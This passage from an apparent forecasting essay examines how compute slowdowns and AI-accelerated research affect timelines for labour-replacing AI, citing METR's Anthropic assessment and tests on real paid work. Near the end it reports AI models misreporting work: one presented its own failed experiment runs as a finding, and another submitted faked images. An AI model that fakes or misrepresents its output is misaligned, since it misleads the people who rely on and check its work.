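| One working year | 2028 | 2028 | 2030 | 2033 |
| Ten working years | 2029 | 2031 | 2032 | 2039 |

Requiring higher reliability has the same effect as requiring AI to do longer tasks. If the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon, as in the simplest version of METR's curve, requiring 80% reliability quadruples the 50% horizon AI needs. In the table's seven-month case, the slowdown delays the date when AI can do one-year tasks by about three years at 50% reliability and by almost six at 80%.

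Forecasters who believe the recent trend will last until 2029 therefore have much less reason to worry about computing limits than those who expect a return to the older trend. The effect of a slowdown also depends on how long a horizon AI needs to replace human labour, which is unknown. A slowdown in 2029 doesn't matter if one month is enough, but it could matter a great deal if AI needs the equivalent of ten years' experience in a job.

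Whitfill and colleagues also tried a version in which extra compute helps less and less, to account for the flattening in their test. The delay for one-week tasks rose from two years to seven. Diminishing returns raise the compute needed for every later milestone, so more of the remaining growth falls in the slow years. The starting point of that forecast is just as outdated, but the result shows that the length of the delay depends heavily on whether the trend line stays straight.

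### Freezing growth and losing chips

The forecasting model AI Futures published in December 2025 includes human researchers and AI assistance as well as compute. One of its developers used it to estimate what would happen if training and experiment compute stopped growing completely. In the default run, which uses Kokotajlo's parameters, compute growth already slows gradually over the coming years.

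| When compute stops growing | Automated Coder | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| No halt | 2030 | 2031 |
| Start of 2029 | March 2031 | 2035 |
| Start of 2027 | 2039 | Well after 2044 |

A compute freeze in 2029 delays the Automated Coder by about a year, since developers would have most of the compute they need by then. It delays superintelligence, a harder milestone, by almost four years. A freeze in 2027 lengthens the wait for the Automated Coder from three years to twelve.

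A rough calculation explains the fourfold figure. The modellers estimate from interviews and surveys that ten times as much experiment compute raises research effort about 2.5-fold. Experiment compute is expected to grow two- to threefold a year, which multiplies research effort by 1.3 to 1.55 each year, while hiring multiplies it by only 1.1 to 1.2. Compute therefore accounts for about 70% of the growth in research effort. After a freeze, the pace of algorithmic progress falls gradually towards 30% of what it would have been, averaging about half over the first dozen years. Algorithmic progress had supplied only about half of the growth in effective compute, and training compute, which had supplied the rest, no longer grows, so effective compute grows at about a quarter of its original pace.

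In Whitfill and colleagues' main model, progress would slow more in the long run. The equations don't include researchers, so a permanent freeze in computing would eventually bring growth in the time horizon close to zero. In the AI Futures version, progress continues at a reduced rate as companies hire more people and use more AI.

These dates come from one set of parameters, and the modellers have since revised their forecasts. In early 2026, Kokotajlo and colleagues moved Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. With that median, a freeze at the start of 2029 would come too late to affect the Automated Coder in more than half of the cases. The project's August forecast, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), is slightly earlier still. It also adds a simulation of the leading company's training run, because a better method improves a model only after the developer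 has used it in training. This change makes progress after the Automated Coder somewhat slower and lets the modellers study cuts in compute. The forecasts now assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, so anyone using them has to account for the chance of deliberate restraint separately.

A cut in a developer's compute is much more severe than a freeze. In a freeze, the developer keeps all its chips. If its compute would otherwise have tripled each year, the developer has a tenth of what it would have had after about two years. A war or a government order to shut down data centres could take away nine tenths of its chips at once.

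*How slower does takeoff go with 10 less compute* estimates that a tenfold cut in compute would make progress about six times slower than freezing compute at its existing level, with an 80% range of 3.5 to eight times. This is on top of the slowdown from the freeze itself. A company that needed two years to get from one milestone to the next with frozen compute would need about twelve with a tenth of its chips.

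The sixfold figure is less than ten because the company still has its best model and can keep training it. In this calculation, a model's ability depends on all the effective compute used in training so far, while the chips determine how much the company can add each month. A tenfold cut in compute reduces that monthly addition tenfold, so progress at first slows by the same factor. It then partly recovers as better methods make each FLOP more effective. The cut also reduces useful research effort, which the modellers estimate falls about 2.5-fold. Progress would stay nearly ten times slower if new ideas were extremely hard to find, but the slowdown would approach 2.5-fold if they were easy to find.

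The estimate probably understates the delay that a real cut in computing would cause, because it treats AI development as one continuous training run. Sometimes a new method requires the developer to train a model from scratch, and doing that with a tenth of the chips would take far longer than adding to an existing model.

### The argument that AI comes by about 2030 or much later

Many forecasters argue that general AI will either arrive by about 2030 or take much longer, because growth in computing will slow. According to 80,000 Hours, AI improves fastest while compute and the number of researchers grow fastest, and neither can keep up its recent pace. OpenAI grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in March 2025, and a few more tenfold increases would exhaust the supply of talented people. AI chips already use about half of the most advanced chipmaking capacity, so after one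 more doubling, their output can grow only as fast as manufacturers build new factories.

Those factories depend on lithography machines from a single Dutch company, ASML. Even at full capacity, ASML might supply only enough machines from 2029 to raise world chip production by 20% a year. If each chip also improves by 30% a year, computing power grows by a little over 50% a year. At that rate, 80,000 Hours expects progress that used to take two years to take three to five, or five to seven if growth in the research workforce also slows.

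*Slowdown After 2028*, a forum post by Vladimir Nesov, argues that repeating this decade's growth in pretraining compute would take until about 2050 unless AI becomes a transformative commercial success by about 2029. The arithmetic is plausible. Six years of 4.3-fold annual growth multiply compute by about 6,300, and the same increase takes about 20 years at 1.56-fold a year.

To turn a slower trend into a probability, a forecaster has to assume a distribution for the unknown amount of effective compute required. A simple choice is to spread the probability evenly over the next ten orders of magnitude. The chance of reaching the requirement in any year is then proportional to the number of orders of magnitude developers cover that year. The table starts in January 2027, with compute growing 4.3-fold a year and algorithms improving threefold a year. In the two slowdown cases, compute growth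 drops to 1.4-fold a year in January 2030.

| | No slowdown | Slowdown, steady algorithmic progress | Slowdown, proportional algorithmic progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance in each year from 2027 to 2029 | 11% | 11% | 11% |
| Chance in each year from 2030 | 11% | 6% | 3% |
| Even odds by | 2031 | 2032 | 2036 |
| 80% chance by | 2034 | 2037 | 2048 |

The yearly figures are chances estimated at the start of the forecast. If the event has not happened by the start of 2029, its chance of happening that year is 14%. If it still has not happened by the start of 2030, the chance for that year is 9% with steady algorithmic progress and 4% if that progress slows in proportion to computing growth. The slowdown therefore supports "by 2030 or much later" only if algorithmic progress depends strongly on compute. With steady algorithmic progress, the years just after 2030 are still quite likely dates.

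The probabilities 80,000 Hours gives are also milder than the slogan. Barring a major pause, it puts roughly 40% on AI with transformative effects within the next few years, 30% on a medium scenario that ends before 2036, and 30% on everything else, including a wait of decades. It adds that these figures can move by 25 percentage points depending on the day. If "the next few years" means up to the end of 2029, the chance of such AI arriving is about 15% a year until then. Half of the remaining 60% falls between 2030 and 2035, so if such AI hasn't arrived by 2030, it has an even chance of arriving in the next six years, or about 11% a year.

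METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) assumes that growth in computing slows. Compute grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029 and twofold in 2030, and its growth then slows gradually to 1.25-fold a year by 2058. The number of human researchers doubles every year until 2029 and then grows by only 10% a year. The model's median date for AI being able to do 99% of AI research and development is still mid-2032, because AI takes over a growing share of the work as growth in human labour slows. Dates after 2036 require both of two pessimistic assumptions: that new ideas quickly become harder to find, and that gains in AI ability automate research slowly.

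Thomas Kwa, who built the model in about 15 hours, doesn't put much weight on its exact dates. They also concern only AI research, not labour-replacing AI. But in the model, slower growth in compute doesn't by itself rule out the early 2030s. In the more complex AI Futures Model, Kwa found that changing one assumption, about whether each doubling of the time horizon gets easier, could move the Automated Coder's arrival from 2028 to 2049, a far larger change than the one-year delay from freezing compute in 2029.

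The deadline in the argument could also move. Nesov's later post, *Twenty Years from RSI to Takeoff*, allows for slow-learning general AI between 2028 and 2032 and has the big slowdown in construction starting in 2032, about three years later than before. If revenue keeps paying for more chips, computing grows quickly for longer and the yearly chance stays high for longer. In the table's proportional case, moving the slowdown from 2030 to 2032 brings the date of even odds forward from 2036 to 2031, because developers pass the halfway point before growth slows.

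Compute growth in the slow years could also be less than 1.4-fold a year. Chipmakers fund research from their sales, and rapidly rising research spending has helped improve chips. If sales level off, price-performance may improve more slowly just when compute growth depends mainly on it. If compute grew only 1.2-fold a year and algorithmic progress slowed in proportion, the thousandfold gap would take almost 22 years to close.

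A slowdown therefore changes the shape of a forecast more than its centre, because the early part of the distribution barely moves while the late part stretches over decades. The AI Futures Project gives this as one reason why a forecaster can become less certain after a year of disappointing progress. The forecaster shifts probability from the next few years to a period when compute and the research workforce grow more slowly, so the same range of possible requirements covers many more years.

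## Allowing for AI that speeds up AI research

How much a computing slowdown delays labour-replacing AI depends partly on whether people or AI systems do the research. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, experiment compute is the only input to algorithmic progress, so progress has to slow when compute stops growing fast. That could change if AI systems take over part of the research, because algorithmic progress would speed up and produce better AI, which would then take over more of the research. If this feedback loop is strong enough, algorithms could keep improving quickly even if companies add few new chips.

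Several AI companies reported in 2026 that AI was already speeding up their research. But AI mainly adds labour, and researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. A researcher who writes code ten times faster still has to wait for the experiments to finish. Denain and Wu point out that companies also use computing power to generate synthetic data and train models they never release before a final training run.

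### Labour and experiments in one formula

In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Ryan Greenblatt proposes a simple formula for how the two inputs combine:

pace of algorithmic progress = labour^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45

Each quantity is a multiple of what it would have been without help from AI. The exponents add up to one, so doubling both inputs doubles the pace. Doubling labour alone raises it only 1.46-fold.

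Faster researchers also do nothing to enlarge the training runs, which are a separate source of progress. Greenblatt attributes about two thirds of AI progress to algorithms and one third to growth in training compute. If both kinds of compute stay on trend,

overall pace = 2/3 × labour^0.55 + 1/3

Doubling labour therefore makes AI progress only about 1.3 times as fast. For overall progress to be twice as fast, algorithms have to improve 2.5 times as fast (2/3 × 2.5 + 1/3 = 2), which takes 5.3 times as much labour. Greenblatt isn't sure of the exponents and considers two quite different pairs of them somewhat plausible.

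| Exponent on labour | Exponent on experiment compute | Labour needed to double overall progress |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 3.7 times |
| 0.55 | 0.45 | 5.3 times |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 21 times |

The labour requirement also depends on how progress is split between algorithms and training compute. At Crox's growth rates, 3.6-fold a year for training compute and threefold for algorithms, algorithms supply only 46% of progress, and the labour requirement is about eightfold. Greenblatt understands the AI Futures Project's model to require the same.

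In this formula, a "labour" value of four means that AI helps a company as much as if all its technical staff, without AI, did everything four times as fast, including thinking and meetings. Hiring four times as many people would help much less, because they can't divide up every problem and have to coordinate.

Most published figures measure how much work gets done with AI rather than how much faster research progresses. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers each produced eight times as much code as before, which Anthropic called "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* that OpenAI's agents do three days' work for each day its human researchers work. Agents can do a lot of work that nobody would have paid a person to do, and people still have to do the work that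 agents can't. If AI makes half of a researcher's work ten times faster but not the other half, the researcher is only 1.8 times as fast overall.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most detailed outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's team, equivalent to roughly two and a half full-time staff, was at Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October. It interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models free of charge, mostly for data analysis.

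METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or three times as fast. The published evidence comes mainly from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| Analysis | Growth of the index since October 2025, relative to the earlier rate |
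|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

METR offered two possible reasons for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies. The main estimate also depends on models that Anthropic hadn't released. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the public models alone would also fit a single jump with Claude Mythos Preview and no lasting change in pace. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, another name for AI research feedback.)

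METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up, but thought other factors had probably contributed when the acceleration began in late 2025. For example, Anthropic may have adopted large-scale reinforcement learning late, which could have sped up its progress even if AI had done no research. METR's reasons for attributing most of the current speed-up to AI aren't public, so outsiders can't tell how well it ruled out this explanation.

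Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic also cancelled a planned check of how it divided its compute between safety and making models more capable. METR disclosed that one member of its team had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed that person's work.

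Anthropic's own published estimate was slightly lower. In an August document, it said that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version of that document, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two and it considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

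According to Bot Mutiny, METR found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training, though researchers saw signs that this could change soon. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR also found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

### From twofold progress to tenfold labour

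If AI has doubled the pace of overall progress, it must have sped up researchers much more. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much in three steps:

1. Doubling overall progress means that algorithms improve about 2.5 to three times as fast. Cotra widens this to two to three times, because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.
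2. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, each has an exponent of 0.5. The labour speed-up is then the square of the speed-up in algorithms, or four- to ninefold.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. The help from AI has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace, so by now the labour speed-up may need to be about tenfold.

Cotra works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence. The tenfold estimate is therefore a calculation of what METR's conclusion would require, not a test of it.

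Cotra does cite one independent figure, from informal polls on Anthropic's internal messaging system in which staff reported that the latest model made them 12 times as fast. METR treated these polls as very loose evidence because people answered with emoji reactions. METR (2026) had also criticised the sample size and framing of a staff survey in an earlier Anthropic risk report, and noted that earlier research had shown that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

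Another comparison suggests that these self-reports are too high. When Anthropic reported a fourfold productivity gain from Claude Mythos Preview, Greenblatt's low-confidence guess for the labour speed-up was 1.55. If staff exaggerated by the same factor in October, the October figure of 12 falls to about 4.7. Greenblatt's formula then puts overall progress at 1.9 times as fast, which happens to match METR's main estimate. But nobody knows whether the exaggeration stayed the same, and the two estimates would no longer match if ideas have become much harder to find.

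### Why some forecasts moved to 2027

The assessment strongly affected the AI Futures Project's forecasts. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimate that AI has sped up progress to 1.7 times its earlier rate. METR's figures imply about the same, since adding 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9 gives 1.72. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of a speed-up this large by November 2026 below 4%.

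All the forecasters in the project now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, unless companies or governments choose to slow development substantially. They also give a 35–65% chance that TED-AI, which could automate all white-collar work, will arrive before 2028. They reached the 2027 date in several ways.

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent rise in AI's research taste, meaning its skill at choosing and interpreting experiments | July or September 2027 |
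| Extend the labour speed-ups that staff reported | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's data on how much of its research AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend the rise in research speed-up per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only the runs of the AI Futures Model that match a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The methods are less independent than they look because they all rely on roughly a year of data, much of it from Anthropic. If METR overestimated AI's contribution or staff exaggerated their gains, several of the dates are too early for the same reason.

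The February date has another weakness. If a model gave an event less than a 4% chance and the event then seems to happen, the model may have had the wrong settings or left out something important. Selecting the runs that match the event assumes that only the settings were wrong. Lifland and colleagues examined several explanations for the error but couldn't reach strong conclusions. They found that the date moves later if the selected runs must also match a 1.2-fold speed-up in May.

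A rise from 1.2-fold in May to 1.7-fold in November would be remarkable. Under Greenblatt's formula, it would mean that the labour speed-up grew from 1.6-fold to 3.7-fold in six months. At that rate, it would reach about 19-fold after another year. Extrapolations therefore give very early dates, and a modest error in either month's figure changes those dates a lot.

Few forecasters had expected AI to speed up research so soon. In the pilot study *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), the median expert gave a 20% chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029, and superforecasters gave 8%. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

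### The argument that chips did much of the work

The economist Karthik Tadepalli at first largely accepted METR's findings but changed position within weeks. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as a cause, but not faster growth in experiment compute. In Greenblatt's formula, doubling experiment compute relative to its trend makes overall progress 1.24 times as fast without any help from AI.

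A company would also have good reason to expand its experiments if AI lets its researchers produce more ideas worth testing, because each extra chip for testing becomes more valuable. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) assumes that Anthropic increased research compute in proportion to the help its researchers got from AI. Under the formula's exponents, labour then accounts for 55% of the joint effect of labour and compute. METR attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI, and taking 55% of that reduces AI's share to 44%. The labour speed-up needed to double overall progress also falls, from 5.3-fold to 2.5-fold.

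Anthropic's spending makes the full version of this argument hard to accept. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) reports a trend of fourfold yearly growth. For experiment compute to end a year 2.5 times above that trend, it would have to grow tenfold. If total compute grew only fourfold, the share used for experiments would have to rise 2.5-fold, which is impossible if it was already above 40%. Chips were also scarce, and Anthropic needed many of them to serve its customers. But the fourfold trend covers several years, so growth in the past year could have been faster. Experiment compute probably explains part of the acceleration, but less than Tadepalli's assumption implies.

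The two attributions are also useful for different questions. If Anthropic expanded its experiments only because AI had made its researchers more productive, then AI caused the whole gain in the sense that it wouldn't have happened without AI. But forecasting what happens when compute stops growing requires Tadepalli's split, because the part of the gain that came from extra experiments would shrink or disappear.

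The table shows how much faster AI itself would be making overall progress, depending on which figures one accepts.

| METR's estimate of the acceleration | AI causes 80% of it | AI causes 44% of it |
|---|---|---|
| 1.9 times | 1.7 times | 1.4 times |
| 1.4 times | 1.3 times | 1.2 times |

Even the highest of these has only a moderate effect on the date if it stays constant. If compute grows at its long-run rate and algorithms improve threefold a year, a thousandfold gap takes 2.7 years to close. A constant 1.7-fold speed-up cuts that to 1.6 years, and a 1.2-fold speed-up cuts it to a little over two years. Forecasts of much earlier dates depend on the speed-up continuing to grow.

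### What OpenAI's figures suggest

Tadepalli also doubts that AI has made researchers close to seven or ten times as fast. If they were seven times as fast, Anthropic should prefer losing 91% of its experiment compute, or 98% of its researchers, to losing its best AI models. The 91% follows from Greenblatt's exponents, while the 98% is consistent with assuming that making everyone seven times as fast helps as much as having 49 times the staff.

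OpenAI asked its researchers to consider a similar choice. According to Tadepalli, the median researcher would give up 30% of the team's compute or 40% of its headcount to use the newest AI instead of GPT-5.2. Under the same assumptions, both answers imply that the newest AI makes researchers about 1.3 times as fast, which would speed up overall progress by only 10–12%.

The comparison is with GPT-5.2, though, not with having no AI. If GPT-5.2 had already made researchers 1.5 times as fast, the total speed-up would be about twofold. For the total to reach the 5.3-fold speed-up that doubles overall progress, GPT-5.2 alone would have to have made them four times as fast. That is hard to reconcile with Greenblatt's guess of 1.55 for the newer Mythos Preview. The survey is therefore good evidence against a very large speed-up at OpenAI, but weaker evidence about Anthropic, whose internal models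 and working methods may differ.

OpenAI's measurements of completed work also show that agents have improved a lot but still fail at many tasks. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the company's agents completed, without human help, 46% of research tasks that take people two to four hours. The November edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) puts the figure for March at 23%. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for the systems that run finished models. Such uneven results make a tenfold labour speed-up difficult, because even if AI did 90% of a researcher's work instantly, the remaining 10% would limit the speed-up to tenfold.

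OpenAI expects overall progress to rise less than its measures of activity because AI research has many possible bottlenecks, according to the September edition of its *Research acceleration* (2026). At the time, OpenAI said that it had reached its goal of an automated research intern, which can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, and that it was making strong progress towards an automated researcher by March 2028. People still choose OpenAI's research priorities and judge which results to pursue.

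Tadepalli also points to Google DeepMind. Its research automation looks closer to OpenAI's than to what METR describes at Anthropic, yet its public models caught up with the leaders during 2026. If better internal AI were the main source of progress, a company that was behind should have fallen further behind. Tadepalli concedes that DeepMind may still trail on unreleased models, so this is only mild evidence that other factors still matter more than internal AI.

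The forecast for TED-AI needs a further assumption, since a Superhuman AI Researcher only has to be good at AI research. METR studied progress towards automating that research, and its findings don't show that the resulting AI would also master law, management or teaching. Tadepalli notes that people who expect a long wait often think the obstacle is a lack of data from outside AI research, which a faster researcher can't simply invent. AI research could be automated well before most other work because it is unusually easy to practise on a computer, where many experiments give quick feedback. The argument for an early Superhuman AI Researcher is therefore considerably stronger than the one for TED-AI before 2028.

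### Whether a compute slowdown would still delay the date

Suppose AI eventually makes research labour a hundred times as abundant as it would otherwise be. How much a shortage of chips then matters depends on whether labour can replace experiments. Economists call two inputs complements if each is of little use without more of the other, and substitutes if more of one can make up for less of the other. A more general version of Greenblatt's formula can represent both cases:

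pace of algorithmic progress = (0.55 × labour^ρ + 0.45 × experiment compute^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The inputs are complements when ρ is negative and easy to substitute when it is positive. As ρ approaches zero, the formula turns into Greenblatt's. The table shows the pace after labour has grown a hundredfold, with experiment compute either constant or ten times as large. The values of ρ are illustrations, not estimates.

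| How labour and compute combine | Pace with constant compute | Pace with ten times the compute | Loss from the lack of new chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complements (ρ = −1) | 2.2 times | 20 times | Ninefold |
| Greenblatt's formula (ρ near 0) | 13 times | 35 times | 2.8-fold |
| Substitutes (ρ = 0.5) | 35 times | 48 times | 1.4-fold |

If the inputs are complements, a compute slowdown still delays the date. In the first row, even unlimited labour couldn't raise the pace above 2.2 times without more experiments. That pace wouldn't last either, because ideas get harder to find and extra AI researchers could do little without more chips. Algorithmic progress would again depend on growth in compute, much as it does in Whitfill and colleagues' model.

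If labour can replace experiments, a slowdown in compute growth matters much less. Better researchers might predict which experiments will fail, learn more from small tests, or find errors before wasting a large run. Suppose growth in compute falls to 1.4-fold a year, but AI doubles the pace of algorithmic progress, raising the yearly gain from threefold to ninefold. Effective compute then grows 12.6-fold a year and closes a thousandfold gap in 2.7 years. Without help from AI, closing the gap that quickly would require compute to keep growing at its long-run rate of 4.3-fold a year.

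Greenblatt expects results close to the middle row while the inputs change by less than a factor of about 30, and is less sure about larger changes. In that case, slower compute growth would still slow progress a lot, but progress would remain far faster than it would be without AI. If AI can already do most of the research when compute growth slows, it could keep improving algorithms, whereas an earlier slowdown would delay the arrival of that AI.

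AI labour needs chips, so the two inputs are less separate than they are in the formula. Udinmwen reports that the heaviest users among OpenAI's researchers run up as much as $23,000 a day in computing costs for coding agents. A company with a fixed stock of chips has to divide them between AI systems that do research and the experiments those systems run. More efficient algorithms ease this conflict because the same chips can then run more of these systems.

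Whether the loop could accelerate with a fixed stock of chips depends on a quantity that Davidson and others call *r*:

r = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency / growth rate of research inputs

An *r* of 1 means that each doubling of research inputs doubles efficiency. If each doubling of efficiency in turn doubles the research input from AI, the pace stays constant. Progress keeps accelerating if *r* is above 1 and slows as ideas get harder to find if *r* is below 1. This threshold assumes that all the inputs grow with AI's abilities. If experiment compute is fixed and Greenblatt's exponents are right, doubling labour raises the combined input only 1.46-fold, so *r* has to exceed about 1.8 for progress to accelerate.

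Methods that work better at large scale can make *r* look too high, because part of their measured gain comes from larger training runs and wouldn't occur on a fixed stock of chips. Davidson thinks the error is small, because AI companies probably measure algorithmic progress every few months. In Davidson's example with a full year between measurements, the correction reduces the gain from 3.3-fold to 2.5-fold, which lowers *r* by about a quarter. That makes little difference if *r* is 3, but it would move an *r* of 2 below the threshold of 1.8.

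### Data that would narrow the disagreement

A year-by-year record of experiment compute, separate from final training runs, would test Tadepalli's explanation directly. If Anthropic's experiment compute stayed on trend after October 2025, AI labour probably caused most of the current acceleration. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that the company report how much of its AI research is done by AI and how it allocates its compute. Figures from a single date wouldn't be enough, because Tadepalli's argument is about how the allocation changed.

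Companies could also test each year's methods at the previous year's scale, as Davidson suggests, and publish the gain in efficiency. This would show how much algorithms improve when training runs don't grow. To measure the labour speed-up, staff at every leading company could answer a version of OpenAI's question about giving up compute or colleagues in which the alternative is having no AI at all. Greenblatt would rather hear from employees who understand exactly what such a question means, even if they aren't a representative sample.

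None of these would show how well labour substitutes for experiments. A company could best measure that by randomly assigning research teams to larger or smaller computing budgets, and to stronger or weaker AI, then comparing the improvements they find. If teams with the best AI made nearly as much progress with a tenth of the chips, forecasters could worry much less about a computing slowdown. If those teams ran out of useful work while waiting for experiments, the date would still depend heavily on how fast companies can add chips.

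## From able systems to replaced labour

An AI that can do a job replaces a worker only when an employer uses it instead of a person. It has to do the whole job without serious mistakes and cost less than the worker's wage. Developers need enough inference compute to run many copies, and physical work also requires robots. Firms, regulators and customers also have to accept it. Computing trends affect some of these conditions much more than others.

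| Condition | What sets the pace | Effect of slower growth in computing |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability over whole jobs | Better models | Large |
| Cost below the wage | Chip prices and more efficient models | Moderate |
| Enough copies | Inference compute and the size of the model | Large only if the first able models are very big |
| Robots for physical work | Factories, parts and practice data | Small |
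| Adoption | Law, trust and reorganisation | Almost none |

Labour-replacing AI, as defined at the start, exists once AI can do most paid work at a competitive cost. The last three conditions mostly affect how soon after that people lose work to it.

### Tests on real paid work

According to *The Epoch Brief*, Epoch AI tried to automate its own staff's work by giving six models 11 tasks from five areas, including graphic design, data tools and research design. Each model had about the same resources as a new employee, including a workspace and a Google account, and one attempt without help. Epoch AI scored the work against the requirements it sets for people, so 100% would mean that it could hand the task over to the model. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report an average of 65% for the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra.

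A person who submitted any of that work would have had to redo or correct it. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models and allowed them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested the newer versions and four other models in November. None of the six met the standard for an employee, although Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra have the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

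We can learn little about hospitals or shops from eleven tasks at one research institute. The test is also harsher than a real first week, when a new employee can ask questions. The average score may also fail to reflect progress. Epoch AI dropped a chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually got it right first time, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step in its daily work. If Epoch AI keeps removing tasks that AI has mastered, the score could stay at 65% while AI takes over more of the work.

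The Remote Labor Index covers a wider range of work, with projects in 23 fields such as architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, 358 freelancers supplied its 240 freelance projects, which are worth $144,000 in total. Professionals needed a median of 11.5 hours per project and a mean of 28.9, according to Xinzhiyuan's *AI打工大排行* (2026). Human graders compare the AI's work with a professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version.

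The best agent passed 2.5% of the projects when the index appeared in October 2025. Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8% in July 2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Press reports gave 16.1%, which matches 35 of the 218 projects that Fable 5 had attempted before US export controls interrupted the test. The 15.8% figure matches 38 of 240, so the testers may have finished the remaining projects later.

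The set-up gave Fable 5 some help. A second AI acted as a demanding client, opening the files and sending faulty work back. The testers also allowed Fable 5 up to $150 per project, compared with $50 for the other new models. If the odds of success kept rising as fast as they did in those eight months, AI would pass half of the projects in early 2027 and nine tenths before the end of that year. But that extrapolation is based on two points, and a bigger budget and a better set-up may have produced much of the rise between them.

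METR's time horizon depends on tasks being harder for AI when they take humans longer, but Xinzhiyuan reports that this link does not hold for these projects. A long horizon in software may therefore be a poor guide to whether AI can do an animator's work. How the work is checked also matters for forecasts based on other measures. AI graders overrated GPT-5.5 almost threefold, and in one 3D modelling project GPT-5.5 submitted faked images that only someone who opened the 3D model could detect.

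AI systems score much higher on OpenAI's GDPval than on the Remote Labor Index. GDPval covers 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US output. Experienced professionals wrote the tasks, and others compare the AI's work with a person's without knowing which is which. OpenAI reported in December 2025 that GPT-5.2 matched or beat the professional in about 71% of comparisons. The same model passed 2.5% of projects on the Remote Labor Index.

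Much of that difference probably comes from the tasks. A GDPval task comes with the necessary materials and requires something like a report or a spreadsheet, while a freelance project can require several kinds of file that have to fit together. Even so, Brand and Burnham (2026) judge in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* that the tasks in both tests are too self-contained for a high score to imply that AI could automate a profession.

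In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) criticise GDPval for choosing fields by their share of the economy. Their test has 206 tasks in 11 fields where they expect the strongest models to matter most, such as chip design and quantitative trading, and it deliberately omits government and real estate. That selection is sensible for comparing models, but GDPval's is better for forecasting labour-replacing AI because most people don't work in fields like chip design.

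None of these four tests covers a whole job. Mollick (2026) points out in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* that using a computer is one task among many in most jobs.

### What unreliable work costs

An employer can let an AI try each task first and give the failures to a person. This saves money if

chance of success × cost of a person > cost of running the AI + cost of checking its work

A project in the Remote Labor Index pays $600 on average. With a 15.8% chance of success, trying the AI first saves an expected $95, while running it could cost up to $150. The attempt loses money at that price even if checking is free. If someone also spends an hour on checking, at $40, the AI has to succeed at least 32% of the time. (The calculation assumes that AI does as well on expensive projects as on cheap ones.)

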